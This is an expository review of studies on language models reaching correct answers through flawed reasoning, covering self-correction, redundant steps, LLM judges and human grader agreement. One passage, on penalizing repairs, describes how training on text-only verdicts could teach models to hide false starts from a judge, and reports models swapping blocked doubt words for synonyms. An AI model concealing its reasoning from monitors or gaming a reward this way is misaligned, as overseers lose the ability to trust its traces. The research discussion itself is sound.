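The gap between 83% and 63% is also inconclusive. Mang and colleagues do not report how many problems were in each group. If 18 problems had miracle steps, for example, 83% would be 15 of them, and three fewer would eliminate most of the gap. Even if the gap is real, it shows only that the model could more easily reach the correct answer on those problems, whether through memory, approximation or unwritten calculation. Mang and colleagues describe the link to memorization as correlational. Changing the numbers in the problems would be a better test, since a memorized answer would then be wrong while a shortcut would often still work.

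### How common unsound correct solutions are

Zheng and colleagues published early figures in December 2024, after having experts annotate solutions by open models of the time. Among solutions with a correct answer, the share with an error was 3.5% on grade-school problems, 18.8% on the MATH dataset, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH, another set of very hard problems. Those models are long outdated. The researchers also discarded about 30% of all solutions because the annotators could not agree on them, so the figures leave out many doubtful cases.

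The human labels collected by Mang and colleagues show a broadly similar pattern. For the small model in the table above, annotators judged 152 of 403 correct answers (38%) unsound. That is more than the 131 flaws in the table, so the two counts evidently do not cover the same solutions, or some solutions have no listed type. Across this model and a second version that the researchers trained with rubrics, annotators judged 14% of correct answers unsound on MATH500, 41% on AIME2024, 45% on AMC2023 and 53% on OlympiadBench. The standard was strict, since an unchecked precondition was enough to make a solution unsound.

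Mang and colleagues assembled 32 challenge questions to test whether stronger models have the same problem. The small model had reached the correct answer to each question at least once in 32 attempts, but never through sound reasoning. Four leading models of 2025 then answered each question once, and human annotators read the solutions.

| Model | Correct answers | Unsound | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
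| GPT-5 | 29 | 4 | 14% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 27 | 8 | 30% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 26 | 11 | 42% |
| o4-mini | 25 | 12 | 48% |

These shares are a poor guide to how often the models reason badly on ordinary questions, because the researchers deliberately chose questions on which a model can reach the answer without a valid argument. The samples are also small. GPT-5 had 4 unsound solutions out of 29, so its true rate on similar questions could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 31%. And o4-mini tended to write very short solutions, which the annotators found hard to assess. The researchers note that this may have raised its rate, so part of the 48% could come from omitted justifications.

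One question in the set shows a leap that is invalid but easy to repair. In a triangle of numbers, every row has a 1 at each end, and each number in between is one more than the sum of the two above it. The solver must find the last digit of the sum of row 2023. Gemini and Claude listed values of a quantity in their solutions, saw that it was the same at 21 as at 1, and claimed without proof that it repeats.

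If the quantity was the last digit of the row sum, the claim that it repeats every 20 rows was correct, but a single match does not prove it. Rows 2 and 4 add up to 2 and 12, which end in the same digit, but rows 3 and 5 add up to 5 and 27, so the last digit does not repeat every two rows. The proof is short once you know that row n adds up to 2ⁿ − n.

In another question, points D, E, C and F lie on a line, and all four models overlooked that they might not be in that order. Many people would assume the order given, so this may be a flaw only by a very strict standard.

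### Errors that the answer depends on

The solutions collected by Yeadon and colleagues are a better guide to recent models, because the questions weren't chosen to produce lucky answers. The researchers started with 228 questions in physics and related fields from Humanity's Last Exam. They removed those that had images, lacked an exact answer to match, or required only factual recall. They then set aside nine for a pilot and dropped 11 that were ill-posed or had several defensible answers, which left 79. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered every question once, in numbered steps.

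The selected questions are unusually hard, and the three models answered only 65% of them correctly. Requiring an exact answer also makes lucky guesses rarer than in a multiple-choice test.

Of the 154 solutions with a correct answer, 24 contained an error, or 16%. The researchers sorted these by the role of the error in the solution:

- **Repaired or exploratory (8):** the error was in a line of work that the model abandoned, or the model corrected it before the conclusion.
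- **Supplementary claim (7):** the error was in a statement that the answer did not require. In one solution, the model misdescribed the phase of a wave, but the question asked only for its amplitude.
- **Robust conclusion (7):** the error was in the calculation but did not change the result. In one solution, an incorrect extra factor appeared in both of the quantities to be multiplied, and its square was 1.
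- **Load-bearing (2):** the argument for the answer depended on the error.

One of the two load-bearing errors was in an answer to a question about a violin with a mute on its bridge. The solver had to identify which group of parameters in a model of the violin changes, and whether the last parameter in the group goes up or down. That parameter was a resonance frequency, which goes down because the mute adds mass. The solver argued instead that it goes down because an amplitude goes down. With only two possible directions, an irrelevant argument had a good chance of leading to the right one.

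The other question, from a theory with extra dimensions, was how many eigenvalues in a certain series lie below 14. The solver correctly counted three, zero and two others. But it assumed that every non-zero eigenvalue occurs exactly twice, which it had inferred from a misapplied symmetry, and it also used a wrong frequency. The two non-zero eigenvalues are actually different, about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so the count was still right. With a cutoff of 11.82, the correct count would have been two, which is impossible if the non-zero eigenvalues come in identical pairs.

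Only 1.3% of the correct answers therefore depended on an error, compared with 16% that contained one. Yeadon and colleagues present the two cases as illustrations, not as an estimate of how common such errors are. The count of 24 solutions with errors is also uncertain. The lead author had to settle the label in 16 of the cases, and the people and models that prepared the labels knew the reference answers, which may have made it easier to miss subtle errors in solutions that ended correctly. Because the researchers did not count omitted justifications as errors, the 24 would not include a solver who stated a correct result without an argument.

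The studies that reported 38% and 16% differ in their models, subject, question difficulty and definition of a flaw, and no one has applied both definitions to the same solutions. The gap between the two figures therefore doesn't show that newer models reason more soundly.

### Beyond mathematics and physics

Pham and colleagues studied reasoning traces from ten models answering questions about supplied documents. Some questions required combining facts from several passages, and others came from logic sections of entrance and civil service exams. Annotators labelled each step as faithful or unfaithful to the documents. Of the traces with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5% still reached the correct answer.

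This figure is the share of traces with an unfaithful step that reach the correct answer, not the share of correct answers that rest on unfaithful steps. For example, 40 of 100 traces might contain an unfaithful step, with 20 of those 40 and 50 of the other 60 reaching the correct answer. Half of the unfaithful traces would then be correct, but only 20 of the 70 correct answers, or 29%, would come from an unfaithful trace.

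The figure is also limited by how the traces were selected. Pham and colleagues had three language models judge a much larger collection, then built the test set from traces on which the judges disagreed, so it over-represents difficult cases. A step can also be true and still count as unfaithful. If a passage says that someone was born in Lyon and the model adds that Lyon is in France, the step breaks the annotation rules because it uses knowledge from outside the documents. Among the errors in the exam questions, 34.4% were overreaching claims, the category closest to an invalid leap.

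ConceptARC is a collection of visual puzzles. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In *Right Answers, Wrong Reasons*, a workshop paper from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, one model attempted 160 of these puzzles three times each. A second model, acting as the judge, read only the reasoning trace and scored how well the solver had understood the concept. In 38% of the 480 attempts, the score and the correctness of the answer did not match. This figure also includes wrong answers where the solver had understood the concept, so right answers with flawed reasoning made up at most 38% of attempts. Any mistakes by the judge would also affect the figure.

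In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked three models to give both an answer and the rule they had found, and human graders compared these rules with the ones the puzzle designers had intended. For o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 27% of the correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule. The share was about 19% for Claude Sonnet 4 and about 7% for people, although roughly another 19% of the human rules for correct answers could not be classified. The comparison is not quite even, because the people saw pictures while the models in this test received grids of numbers.

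In one puzzle, arbitrary numbers stand for colours, and the answer is the colour in the middle of the input. Claude instead proposed finding the numbers that occur least often, sorting them, and returning the second smallest, or the only one if there is just one. This rule fits all the examples and gives the correct answer, even though it sorts arbitrary codes. Beger and colleagues explicitly avoid calling such rules incorrect.

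It is hard to say what would count as an unsupported leap in such a puzzle, because a few examples never logically determine a rule. Even the intended rule goes beyond the evidence. People prefer it because it is simpler and seems more likely to work on the next grid.

Researchers can test that expectation without reading the reasoning. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each, to give a rule that fits by accident more chances to fail. The most accurate model solved about 63% of the individual grids, but every model solved all ten grids on less than 24% of the puzzles. A model that solves all ten has very probably found a rule that works, but it may also have the right rule when it gets a grid wrong, since Beger and colleagues found that models sometimes state the intended rule correctly and then misapply it.

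## Self-correction and redundant steps: flaws or ordinary working?

A trace can contain a false statement or a pointless remark and still include a complete, valid derivation of its answer. Ziashahabi and colleagues tell their judge to flag such traces anyway. In their bat-and-ball example, where the two cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, the response amounts to five lines:

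1. The bat costs $1.00, so the ball must cost $0.10.
2. That can't be right, because the difference is only $0.90.
3. If the ball costs B, the bat costs B + 1.
4. So B + (B + 1) = 1.10, which means 2B = 0.10.
5. The ball costs $0.05.

Lines 3 to 5 rely only on the question. The solution would still be complete without the first two lines, yet the sample verdict is "flawed" because of them.

### The case for calling self-correction a flaw

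Line 1 is false, and the word "must" presents it as a conclusion, not a guess. If sound reasoning may never assert anything false, this reasoning is flawed. But that standard is itself in dispute, and whether a solution meets it depends heavily on wording. A solver who wrote "Suppose the ball costs $0.10. Then the difference is only $0.90, so it doesn't" would make the same discovery without asserting anything false. Mathematicians make such suppositions in every proof by contradiction. The original wording does show that the model stated a result before checking it, which is a reason to be wary of its other unchecked statements.

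The repair might also have been lucky. This possibility mattered to Ziashahabi and colleagues, who let a small model propose the next token (a word or part of a word) to generate text faster, and wanted to know which proposals a larger model could safely accept. For each doubtful proposal, the larger model completed the solution several times with the proposed token and several times without it, and the researchers compared how often the answer was correct. A bad proposal can pass this test because the larger model repairs the damage, in which case the correct answer is no evidence that the proposal was harmless.

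The correct answer in the bat-and-ball response doesn't seem to be luck, since line 2 gives a reason that anyone can check. If the model had written only "The ball costs $0.10. Wait, $0.05," nothing in the text would support the second number, which could have come from memory because the puzzle is famous. A judge can flag that as an unsupported leap without a rule against self-correction.

Finally, someone may act on the early claim before seeing the correction. A shopkeeper who stopped reading after line 1 would charge 10 cents for the ball, and a program that carries out each step as the model writes it might not be able to undo the first one. This objection is good when people or programs use a trace before it is complete, but has little force when they receive the whole solution, including the correction.

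A solver can also retract a claim but keep using it. If the solver had lowered the price of the ball to $0.05 and kept the bat at $1.00, the total would have been $1.05. A judge should flag the uncorrected price of the bat in that case, not the correction to the ball. In the actual response, no later line uses line 1.

### The case against

The simplest reason to treat self-correction as ordinary working is that the final argument is valid. Someone who wants to know whether the ball costs 5 cents can check lines 3 to 5 and ignore the rest. Yeadon and colleagues found an error behind a correct answer in 24 physics solutions. In eight of them, the model had repaired the error or left it behind in an abandoned attempt.

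Solving a hard problem also normally involves trying things that fail. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, had GPT-5 search correct solutions for cases where the model that wrote them took a wrong path, noticed, and recovered. GPT-5 found at most 44 such cases (less than 1%) among 4,800 solutions from each of six standard models. For each of four models trained for long reasoning, it found between 622 and 755.

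Ziashahabi and colleagues switched off their model's extended thinking when they generated the solutions for the judge, so their rule may have affected few solutions in their own project. It would reject many more correct solutions if applied to the output of a reasoning model.

To test whether expressing doubt helps, Kim and colleagues took failed solutions from two standard models, cut them off partway, and let the models continue. In some runs they first inserted a phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?", without indicating what was wrong. About 15% of the failed solutions then reached the correct answer. Some also did so without the phrase, but almost none when they were cut off 90% of the way through. The experiment used only failed solutions, so it does not show how often the same phrase would make a model abandon a correct one.

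The researchers also tried to stop models from expressing doubt. When they blocked nine words, including "wait", "maybe" and "check", accuracy fell by around 10% in two reasoning models. They then fine-tuned five models, each on 800 correct solutions it had written when told not to express uncertainty. All five did worse on AIME24, a 30-problem competition. The strongest fell from 80% to 43.3%, or from 24 problems to 13. Some of the drop may come from the extra training itself, because the fine-tuned models were compared with the original models, not with models trained on 800 ordinary solutions.

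Kim and colleagues add a mathematical argument. Let H₀ be the model's initial uncertainty about the answer, and let η be the level at which the uncertainty is acceptably small. Suppose that, above this level, the model expresses doubt with a probability of at least ρ at every step, and that each expression of doubt reduces the uncertainty by at least δ. Then:

expected number of steps until the uncertainty reaches η ≤ (H₀ − η) / (ρδ)

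For example, if the uncertainty has to fall from 3 bits to 1, the model expresses doubt at 10% of steps, and each expression removes 0.2 bits, the expected number of steps is at most 2 / (0.1 × 0.2) = 100. The formula follows from its assumptions, but these include that every doubt brings the model closer to an answer and that the uncertainty never rises in between. Because the proof largely assumes that doubt is useful, the experiments are better evidence for that claim.

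The last argument against the rule is that penalizing repairs may teach models to hide them. A judge reads only the text, so if a model computed 10 cents internally, rejected it, and wrote only lines 3 to 5, the judge would pass the response. Training on such verdicts would reward the model for leaving out its false starts, even if it made just as many. Newer models could probably do this, since they can solve many problems without written working.

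There is little direct evidence for this. When Kim and colleagues blocked the nine words, the models sometimes wrote "hold on" instead of "wait", or "Another way to see this" instead of "alternatively". The wording can therefore change easily while the behaviour stays the same, but the researchers blocked words during generation and penalized nothing in training. The reasoning models they fine-tuned on solutions that expressed no doubt corrected themselves less and became less accurate, which suggests that the models had partly lost the habit rather than hidden it.

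### Five rules for the same false start

Researchers who label reasoning traces have used at least five different rules for whether self-correction and redundant steps count as flaws. Ziashahabi and colleagues count any self-correction as a flaw, while Mang and colleagues never do.

*InT* counts only errors that no later step corrects or disputes. It starts from solutions with wrong answers and looks for what caused the failure, and an error that the solver has already repaired is unlikely to be the cause. The model that wrote the failed solution compares it with a reference solution, finds the first uncorrected error, and writes a replacement for that step.

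They tested the replacements on 334 problems that the model had failed in all 128 attempts. Continuing 32 times from the original erroneous step solved 29 of the problems at least once, while continuing from the replacement solved 80. The replacement could carry useful information from the reference solution, so this doesn't prove that the model had located the real error. When the model wrote replacements without seeing the reference solution, continuing from them solved only 47 problems.

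In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) label individual steps and count a wrong step as wrong even if the solver repairs it later. They were trying to fix a cheap labelling method called Monte Carlo estimation. In their version, a model continues from a given step eight times, and the step counts as correct if at least one continuation reaches the reference answer. "The ball must cost $0.10" would therefore count as correct if the model corrected the mistake in just one continuation and ended at $0.05.

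To fix this, they have an LLM judge read each successful continuation and decide whether a later step explicitly revises or rejects the step being labeled. If so, the continuation counts as a failure for that step. Suppose three of the eight continuations reach 5 cents and all three retract line 1. The number of successes then drops from three to zero, and line 1's label changes from correct to incorrect.

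Xie, Xu and colleagues checked the labels against human ones, using seven different models to write the continuations. Accuracy was 61% to 67% without the judge and 67% to 69% with a small judge. Some disagreement with the human labels was to be expected even with the judge, because it cannot help when a step is correct but every continuation from it goes wrong.

*SCOPE-RL* almost reverses the first rule. Its "reversion" label applies when a solver needlessly doubts or abandons a correct step. Suppose a response derives $0.05, continues with "Wait, maybe it's $0.10", finds that the difference would be only 90 cents, and returns to $0.05. The table compares this response with the original one under each written rule.

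| Rule | Original response | Correct result, needlessly doubted |
|---|---|---|
| Ziashahabi and colleagues: any self-correction is a flaw | Flag | Probably flag, as redundant |
| Mang and colleagues: corrected errors do not count | Pass | Pass |
| *InT*: only uncorrected errors count | Pass | Pass |
| Xie, Xu and colleagues: a repaired step is still wrong | Line 1 is wrong | The doubted step is correct |
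| *SCOPE-RL*: needless retreat is a fault | No fault label fits line 1 | Reversion |

The entry for line 1 under *SCOPE-RL* is odd because the scoring prompt leaves only "useful" for a step that states a false price. In that prompt, "error" excludes mistakes that the solver explicitly corrects, and "redundant" and "mechanical" apply only to correct steps. Another part of the paper defines an error without an exception for corrected mistakes, and that definition would cover line 1.

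Some of these rules conflict less than they seem to, because some apply to single lines and others to the whole solution. One can consistently call line 1 wrong, as Xie, Xu and colleagues would, and the whole solution sound, as Mang and colleagues would. A process reward model that learned to score line 1 as correct would be learning something false, but a student who handed in all five lines would still deserve credit for the solution.

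The rule used by Ziashahabi and colleagues makes the most sense for their narrow question of whether a particular token did damage. It is much harder to defend as a general definition of flawed reasoning, because it treats a solver who finds and fixes a mistake the same as one who never notices it.

### Corrections based on evidence and corrections based on suspicion

Kim and colleagues asked GPT-5 to sort solvers' self-corrections into two types. A correction is evidence-based, or "reactive", if it follows a clear sign of error, such as a negative angle, a contradiction, or a result that violates a condition in the question. It is suspicion-based, or "proactive", if the solver re-examines the work without such a sign, for example after writing "I'm not sure" or "let me double-check".

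The bat-and-ball correction is evidence-based because a difference of $0.90 violates the condition that the bat costs $1 more. If line 2 had been "Hmm, let me reconsider", the correction would have been suspicion-based. The solution would have been equally valid, since lines 3 to 5 do not depend on why the model started again. But how the model found this mistake is relevant to whether it will find others.

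In the four reasoning models, between 22% and 35% of self-corrections were suspicion-based. The standard models made very few self-corrections of either type, and most of those were evidence-based. Kim and colleagues argue that this is why standard models often fail, because a solution can go wrong while each line still looks reasonable, leaving no contradiction to trigger a correction.

Most suspicions are mistaken, however. The researchers took another 320 responses in which a reasoning model had voiced doubt without evidence, and used GPT-5 to judge whether the solution was on a wrong path at that point. On average across the four models, it was on a wrong path in only 24% of cases, with a range of 16% to 37%. Kim and colleagues argue that these doubts are useful even though they are usually wrong, because the hidden errors would otherwise go unnoticed. All of these figures depend on GPT-5's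 judgments, which they acknowledge may be noisy.

This is a problem for the "reversion" label. About three of every four suspicions concerned correct work, and a judge looking for needless retreat could object to many of them. But whether a check was needed becomes clear only after it is done. A fairer test might be whether the solver abandoned a correct result after the check, or kept returning to the same doubt. The definition in *SCOPE-RL* is close to this test because it requires the reasoning to regress, but the prompt also has the judge look for phrases such as "wait" and "let me reconsider".

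### How consistently judges recognize self-correction

These rules work only if judges can tell self-correction from other kinds of hesitation. In *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026) had three small judge models (Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B) assign every sentence of a trace to one of six categories: self-correction, strategy shift, uncertainty monitoring, verification, restating the problem, or breaking it into parts.

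Their labels agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.72, well above chance but far from perfect. Each sentence could have only one label, and the disagreements were mostly over whether a sentence was a self-correction or a strategy shift. Line 2 of the bat-and-ball response is such a case. It identifies a specific mistake, which makes it a self-correction, but in the original it is followed by "Let's try again" and a switch to algebra, which looks like a strategy shift.

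Yeadon and colleagues permit abandoned approaches but not false statements, so a judge applying their standard has to decide whether the solver dropped a method or retracted a claim. Under the rule used by Mang and colleagues, the solution passes either way.

The kappa of 0.72 covers all six categories, so agreement on self-correction alone may have been lower. Gjølbye and colleagues also measured only agreement between the judges, and three small models could make the same mistake and agree on the wrong label.

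Judges agree more closely when the question is narrower. In *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), the researchers inserted a false claim into a model's reasoning and asked a judge whether the continuation explicitly identified that claim as wrong. The judge's yes-or-no verdicts matched a hand-labelled set perfectly and agreed with an independent second judge's verdicts with a kappa of 0.84. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), which also uses inserted mistakes, three stronger judges agreed with kappas of 0.90 to 0.95 on 238 samples. However, the judge in *The Self-Correction Illusion* was told which claim to look for, while a judge reading an ordinary trace first has to find the mistake.

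### Four things that look redundant

"Redundant" can refer to several kinds of step. The table adds or picks out one example of each in the bat-and-ball solution.

| Kind of step | Example | Can the solution do without it? |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant remark | "Many baseball bats are made of ash." | Yes |
| Repetition | "The ball costs $0.05. So its price is 5 cents." | Yes |
| Routine calculation | "2B = 0.10, so B = 0.05." | No |
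| Double-check | "The bat is then $1.05, and $1.05 + $0.05 = $1.10." | Yes, if the derivation is correct |

A routine calculation isn't redundant, because the argument needs it. *SCOPE-RL* classes such steps as "mechanical" and penalizes them slightly.

A double-check gives the solver and the reader more reason to trust an answer, even when the derivation is already correct. Most formal definitions would still make it redundant in that case, because it adds nothing to the derivation. Suppose a solver's derivations are correct 90% of the time, and a check exposes 80% of the wrong ones without ever rejecting a correct one. Out of 100 answers, 92 pass the check and 90 of those are correct, so confidence in an answer that passes rises from 90% to about 98%. Repeating the answer would leave it at 90%. In the original response, a check exposed the false price in line 1.

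Redundant steps make a deductive argument less efficient, but they don't make it invalid. If a conclusion follows from some premises, it still follows when you add another true statement, so the fact that many bats are made of ash cannot make lines 3 to 5 invalid. If deleting a step makes an argument invalid, the step was not redundant.

Ziashahabi and colleagues treat redundancy as a sign of a confused process. In their flour example, the remark about preheating the oven suggests that the model drifted towards a typical recipe, but it does not make the multiplication less reliable. A judge could fairly object that the question never mentions an oven temperature, but that would be a reason to call the remark unsupported rather than redundant.

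Longer solutions still have more chances to include a mistake. If each of 20 unnecessary statements had a 1% chance of being false, there would be an 18% chance that at least one was false. Seven of the 24 physics solutions mentioned above contained a false statement that they didn't need. A judge that flags those solutions is responding to the false statement, and would have had no reason to flag it if it had been true.

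Data from *SCOPE-RL* suggest that errors and redundant steps change differently with model size. Its judge labelled the steps of five Qwen3.5 models. The share of steps containing an error fell from 16.5% in the smallest model to 0.3% in the largest. The share of redundant steps fell from 12.3% to 7.6% between the two smallest models, but stayed around 7% in the three larger models.

### How well judges detect redundancy

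*Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* introduced ReasonEval, a group of trained models that score each step separately for validity and redundancy. The researchers tested these models, along with prompted judges, on two sets of solutions. The first set had 83 solutions with an invalid step and 76 without. Every final answer in that set was correct, so the judges could not identify the flawed solutions by checking answers. The second set had 150 solutions with a redundant step and 150 without.

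The researchers reported F1, a score that balances missed flaws against false alarms, averaged over flawed and unflawed solutions. Guessing would score about 50. GPT-4, the strongest prompted judge tested, scored 73.2 on invalid steps but only 57.1 on redundant ones. The best ReasonEval models scored 79.6 and 61.6. The researchers attribute the gap between invalid and redundant steps to the inherent ambiguity of redundancy, but the two test sets also came from different sources, which may have contributed.

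The ReasonEval models built on stronger mathematical models were better at finding invalid steps, but not noticeably better at finding redundant ones. You need to know algebra to see that an equation is wrong, but to decide whether a step is superfluous, you also need to know how much explanation the reader wants.

*PRMBench* treats redundancy as one of nine error types. The researchers had GPT-4o alter correct solutions, in this case by inserting unnecessary steps. They state that these steps add computation but do not affect correctness. Volunteers checked a tenth of the benchmark and judged over 92% of the alterations correct.

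The benchmark also classifies "circular logic" as a form of redundancy, meaning reasoning that loops back to an earlier step. Returning to an equation already written down wastes time, but it differs from a circular argument in the usual sense, which fails as a proof because it assumes its conclusion.

The next table shows some of the scores, out of 100. "Soundness" is the average score across four types of error, including false statements and contradictions between steps.

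| Grader | Redundancy | Soundness |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 80.2 | 84.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, prompted as a judge | 63.0 | 71.4 |
| ReasonEval-7B | 61.0 | 63.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 50.4 | 73.9 |
| Average of open process reward models | 50.5 | 60.0 |

The Qwen model had the highest overall score of the open process reward models but did poorly on redundancy. This may not be a defect, because most process reward models are trained only on whether a step is correct, and redundant steps usually are. ReasonEval-7B, the best of these open models on redundancy, was trained on human labels with a separate category for steps that are correct but make no progress. But a larger ReasonEval model scored only 54.8, so the extra category alone is not enough.

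Newer judges show a similar gap. In *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested four recent models on *PRMBench*, with 200 items per group of error types. The "simplicity" group combines redundancy and circular logic. Without seeing the correct answer, o4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite labelled 71% to 77% of steps correctly on simplicity and 84% on soundness. GPT-5.4-nano labelled 67% correctly on simplicity and 70% on soundness.

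Even these percentages overstate how well the models judge. According to the statistics in *PRMBench*, roughly a fifth of the steps in the simplicity items and about a seventh in the soundness items are faulty. If the sample was similar, a judge that passed every step would score about 81% on simplicity and 86% on soundness, higher than any of the four models.

How often the models identified the first faulty step is more informative. Three of them did worse on simplicity (50%, 57% and 64%) than on soundness (71% to 77%), while Gemini scored about the same on both (72% on simplicity and 71% on soundness). Ling and colleagues found that giving the models the correct answer made no significant difference in 11 of 12 comparisons. You would expect this for redundancy, because knowing that the ball costs 5 cents does not help you find the superfluous lines.

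### Penalizing wasted steps in training

*SCOPE-RL* turns its step labels into a reward for training a model. A solution with a wrong answer earns nothing. For a correct answer, let u, m, d, v and e be the shares of useful, mechanical, redundant, reversion and error steps, and let N be the number of steps. The reward is then:

u × (1 − 0.05m)(1 − 0.20d)(1 − 0.25v)(1 − 0.40e) / (1 + 0.5 ln(N + 1))

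The formula penalizes an error only slightly more than a redundant step, even though an error has twice the weight. A solution with six useful steps and three mechanical steps gets a reward of 0.305. Adding a tenth step lowers the reward to 0.263 if the step is redundant, 0.262 if it is a reversion, and 0.258 if it is an uncorrected error. Most of the loss comes from adding a step that is not useful, whatever is wrong with it. The formula therefore mainly rewards short solutions with a high share of useful steps.

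Training with this reward shortened solutions without reducing accuracy. On one set of training problems, the average length fell from 6,948 to 5,815 tokens, while average accuracy rose from 65.9% to 66.4%. On another, the length fell from 6,245 to 5,994 tokens and accuracy rose from 62.4% to 64.8%. Simply instructing the model from the first set to be concise cut the length to 4,115 tokens, but accuracy fell to 62.5%.

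These results seem to conflict with those of Kim and colleagues, whose models became less accurate when they stopped expressing doubt. One likely reason is that *SCOPE-RL* penalizes only needless reversions, not successful corrections. The penalty is also tiny, lowering the reward by at most about half a percent in the five Qwen3.5 models, where reversions made up between 0.6% and 2.1% of steps. The experiment shows that a model can drop some unnecessary steps without becoming less accurate, but it hardly tests the effect of a judge that penalizes self-correction heavily.

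## How far judges and human graders agree

Researchers usually measure a judge's accuracy by comparing its verdicts with human labels. But people disagree with each other about whether reasoning is sound, and even more about what is wrong with it. This disagreement limits how closely a judge can be expected to match human labels.

### How far people agree with each other

In the pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a physics solution contained an error, but they chose the same step as the first error only 43% of the time. Counting neighbouring steps as a match raised this to 64%.

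The annotators also rated each solution's coherence and classified each error by type. The researchers dropped both questions from the main study because the answers carried little information. About 92% of the coherence ratings were identical, and 75% of the error-type labels fell into two categories. In discussion, the annotators disagreed most about exploratory reasoning, where a solver tries an approach and abandons it.

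Two graders can agree that a solution is flawed but have different errors in mind, and they will then probably choose different types of flaw. The solution about pairs of functions described earlier contained three types, so three careful graders could each pick a different one. The share of solutions that are unsound is therefore more trustworthy than a breakdown by type of flaw, such as leaps and coincidences, whether the labels come from people or from a judge.

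For the main study, Yeadon and colleagues prepared two independent sets of labels. For the first, physicists annotated 174 of the 237 solutions, almost always with one person per solution. For the second set, Claude Opus 4.8 annotated every solution, GPT-5.5 challenged its labels, and Claude replied. Claude then saw labels that GPT-5.5 had produced on its own and gave a final verdict.

The physicists and the models agreed on whether the final answer was correct in 95.6% of cases, and on whether the solution contained an error in 79.3%. If each group flagged about 45% of the solutions, the same share as in the final labels, they would agree about half the time by chance, and 79.3% agreement would correspond to a kappa of about 0.58. When both named a faulty step, they named the same one 51% of the time, compared with 15% for random choices.

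The lead author settled the disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label, but consulted Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 in the process. In about three cases, the author also accidentally consulted Fable 5, which later became one of the judges. The final labels are therefore not purely human. They are least certain for the 24 solutions that reach a correct answer through unsound reasoning, most of which the author had to settle. A third of those solutions contain a repaired or abandoned error, the kind of case the pilot annotators disputed most.

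Doubtful labels can make a judge look worse than it is. Without the reference answer, the eight judges in the study named the correct step for 26% of flawed solutions on average. On the 19 solutions where the physicists and the models both chose the same step as the final label, the judges named that step 38% of the time. That is still low, and some of the improvement probably comes from the errors being more obvious.

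Agreement between human annotators gives a rough target for LLM judges. In *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark for language-model reasoning, an LLM agreed with human annotators about as well as they agreed with each other. On identifying flaws, kappa was 0.700 between annotators and 0.703 between the annotators and the LLM. On the easier question of what stance a piece of reasoning took, both figures were 0.921.

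A judge can agree with human graders more often than they agree with each other. Suppose two graders give yes-or-no verdicts, each is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree with each other 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), while a perfect judge would agree with each of them 90% of the time. Graders can also make the same mistakes as each other. The human graders that Sun and colleagues tested scored close to chance on solutions with a missing step, so a judge that agreed with them perfectly would have scored close to chance too.

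### Grading school exams

Judges can disagree with human graders much more than two human graders disagree with each other. For the benchmark in *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 224 handwritten exam answers from high-school students, 16 for each of 14 problems in areas such as trigonometry, sequences and derivatives. They converted the handwriting to text and removed answers in which conversion errors could have affected the grade. Experts scored each answer with a step-by-step marking scheme.

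A second person then graded 50 of the answers without seeing the first grader's scores. The two gave the same score 82% of the time and never differed by two or more points. Four LLM judges received the problem, the reference solution with its marking scheme, and the student's answer, and had to analyse the steps before giving a score. None matched the expert's score more than 38% of the time.

The researchers also had language models, playing the role of a student, write 224 solutions to the same problems, and the experts graded these in the same way. All four judges did better on these solutions.

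| Judge | Exact match, students | Exact match, models | Off by 2 or more, students | Off by 2 or more, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 57.8% | 26.3% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 67.6% | 28.7% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 51.6% | 41.1% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 37.4% | 48.7% | 43.4% |

Mao and colleagues suggest that students' reasoning is harder for language models to grade because it is less predictable to them. When they gave the flawed passages to a small model, the most likely word or symbol in the next step had an average probability of 0.11 in the students' passages and 0.33 in the models'. The students' errors were also more varied. This fits their explanation, but it compares the student and model passages only as whole sets, and the sets may differ in other ways.

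Untidy writing doesn't seem to be the main reason judges agree less with human graders on student work than on model-written solutions. Researchers rewrote 72 student answers that Gemini had misgraded by at least two points, putting them in a standard format without changing the logic, and Gemini was still off by at least two points on 64 of them. But the second human grader checked only student work, so human graders may also agree with each other more closely on model-written solutions. If they do, part of the gap has nothing to do with how judges read human reasoning.

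A judge of reasoning traces reads text written by models, so the model-written solutions are the more relevant comparison. Even on these, the best judge matched the expert's score for only about two-thirds of solutions and was off by two or more points on one in eight.

### Finding an error and underpricing it

A judge can find an error and still give the wrong score. In one published case, a student had to simplify a trigonometric function and prove an inequality about it. The student replaced 2 sin x cos x with 2 sin 2x instead of sin 2x, and did the rest of the work on the wrong function. The expert gave 2 points out of 14. Gemini identified the substitution as a major error but gave 11 points, because it awarded credit for later steps that were consistent with the mistake. It also noted that the wrong function had the same minimum as the right one on the relevant interval.

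In another case, a student checked the first three terms of a sequence and concluded, without proof, that the whole sequence was geometric. The student also made a mistake when adding up a series. Gemini identified both problems but deducted only one point for the missing proof, and gave 10 points where the expert gave 5.

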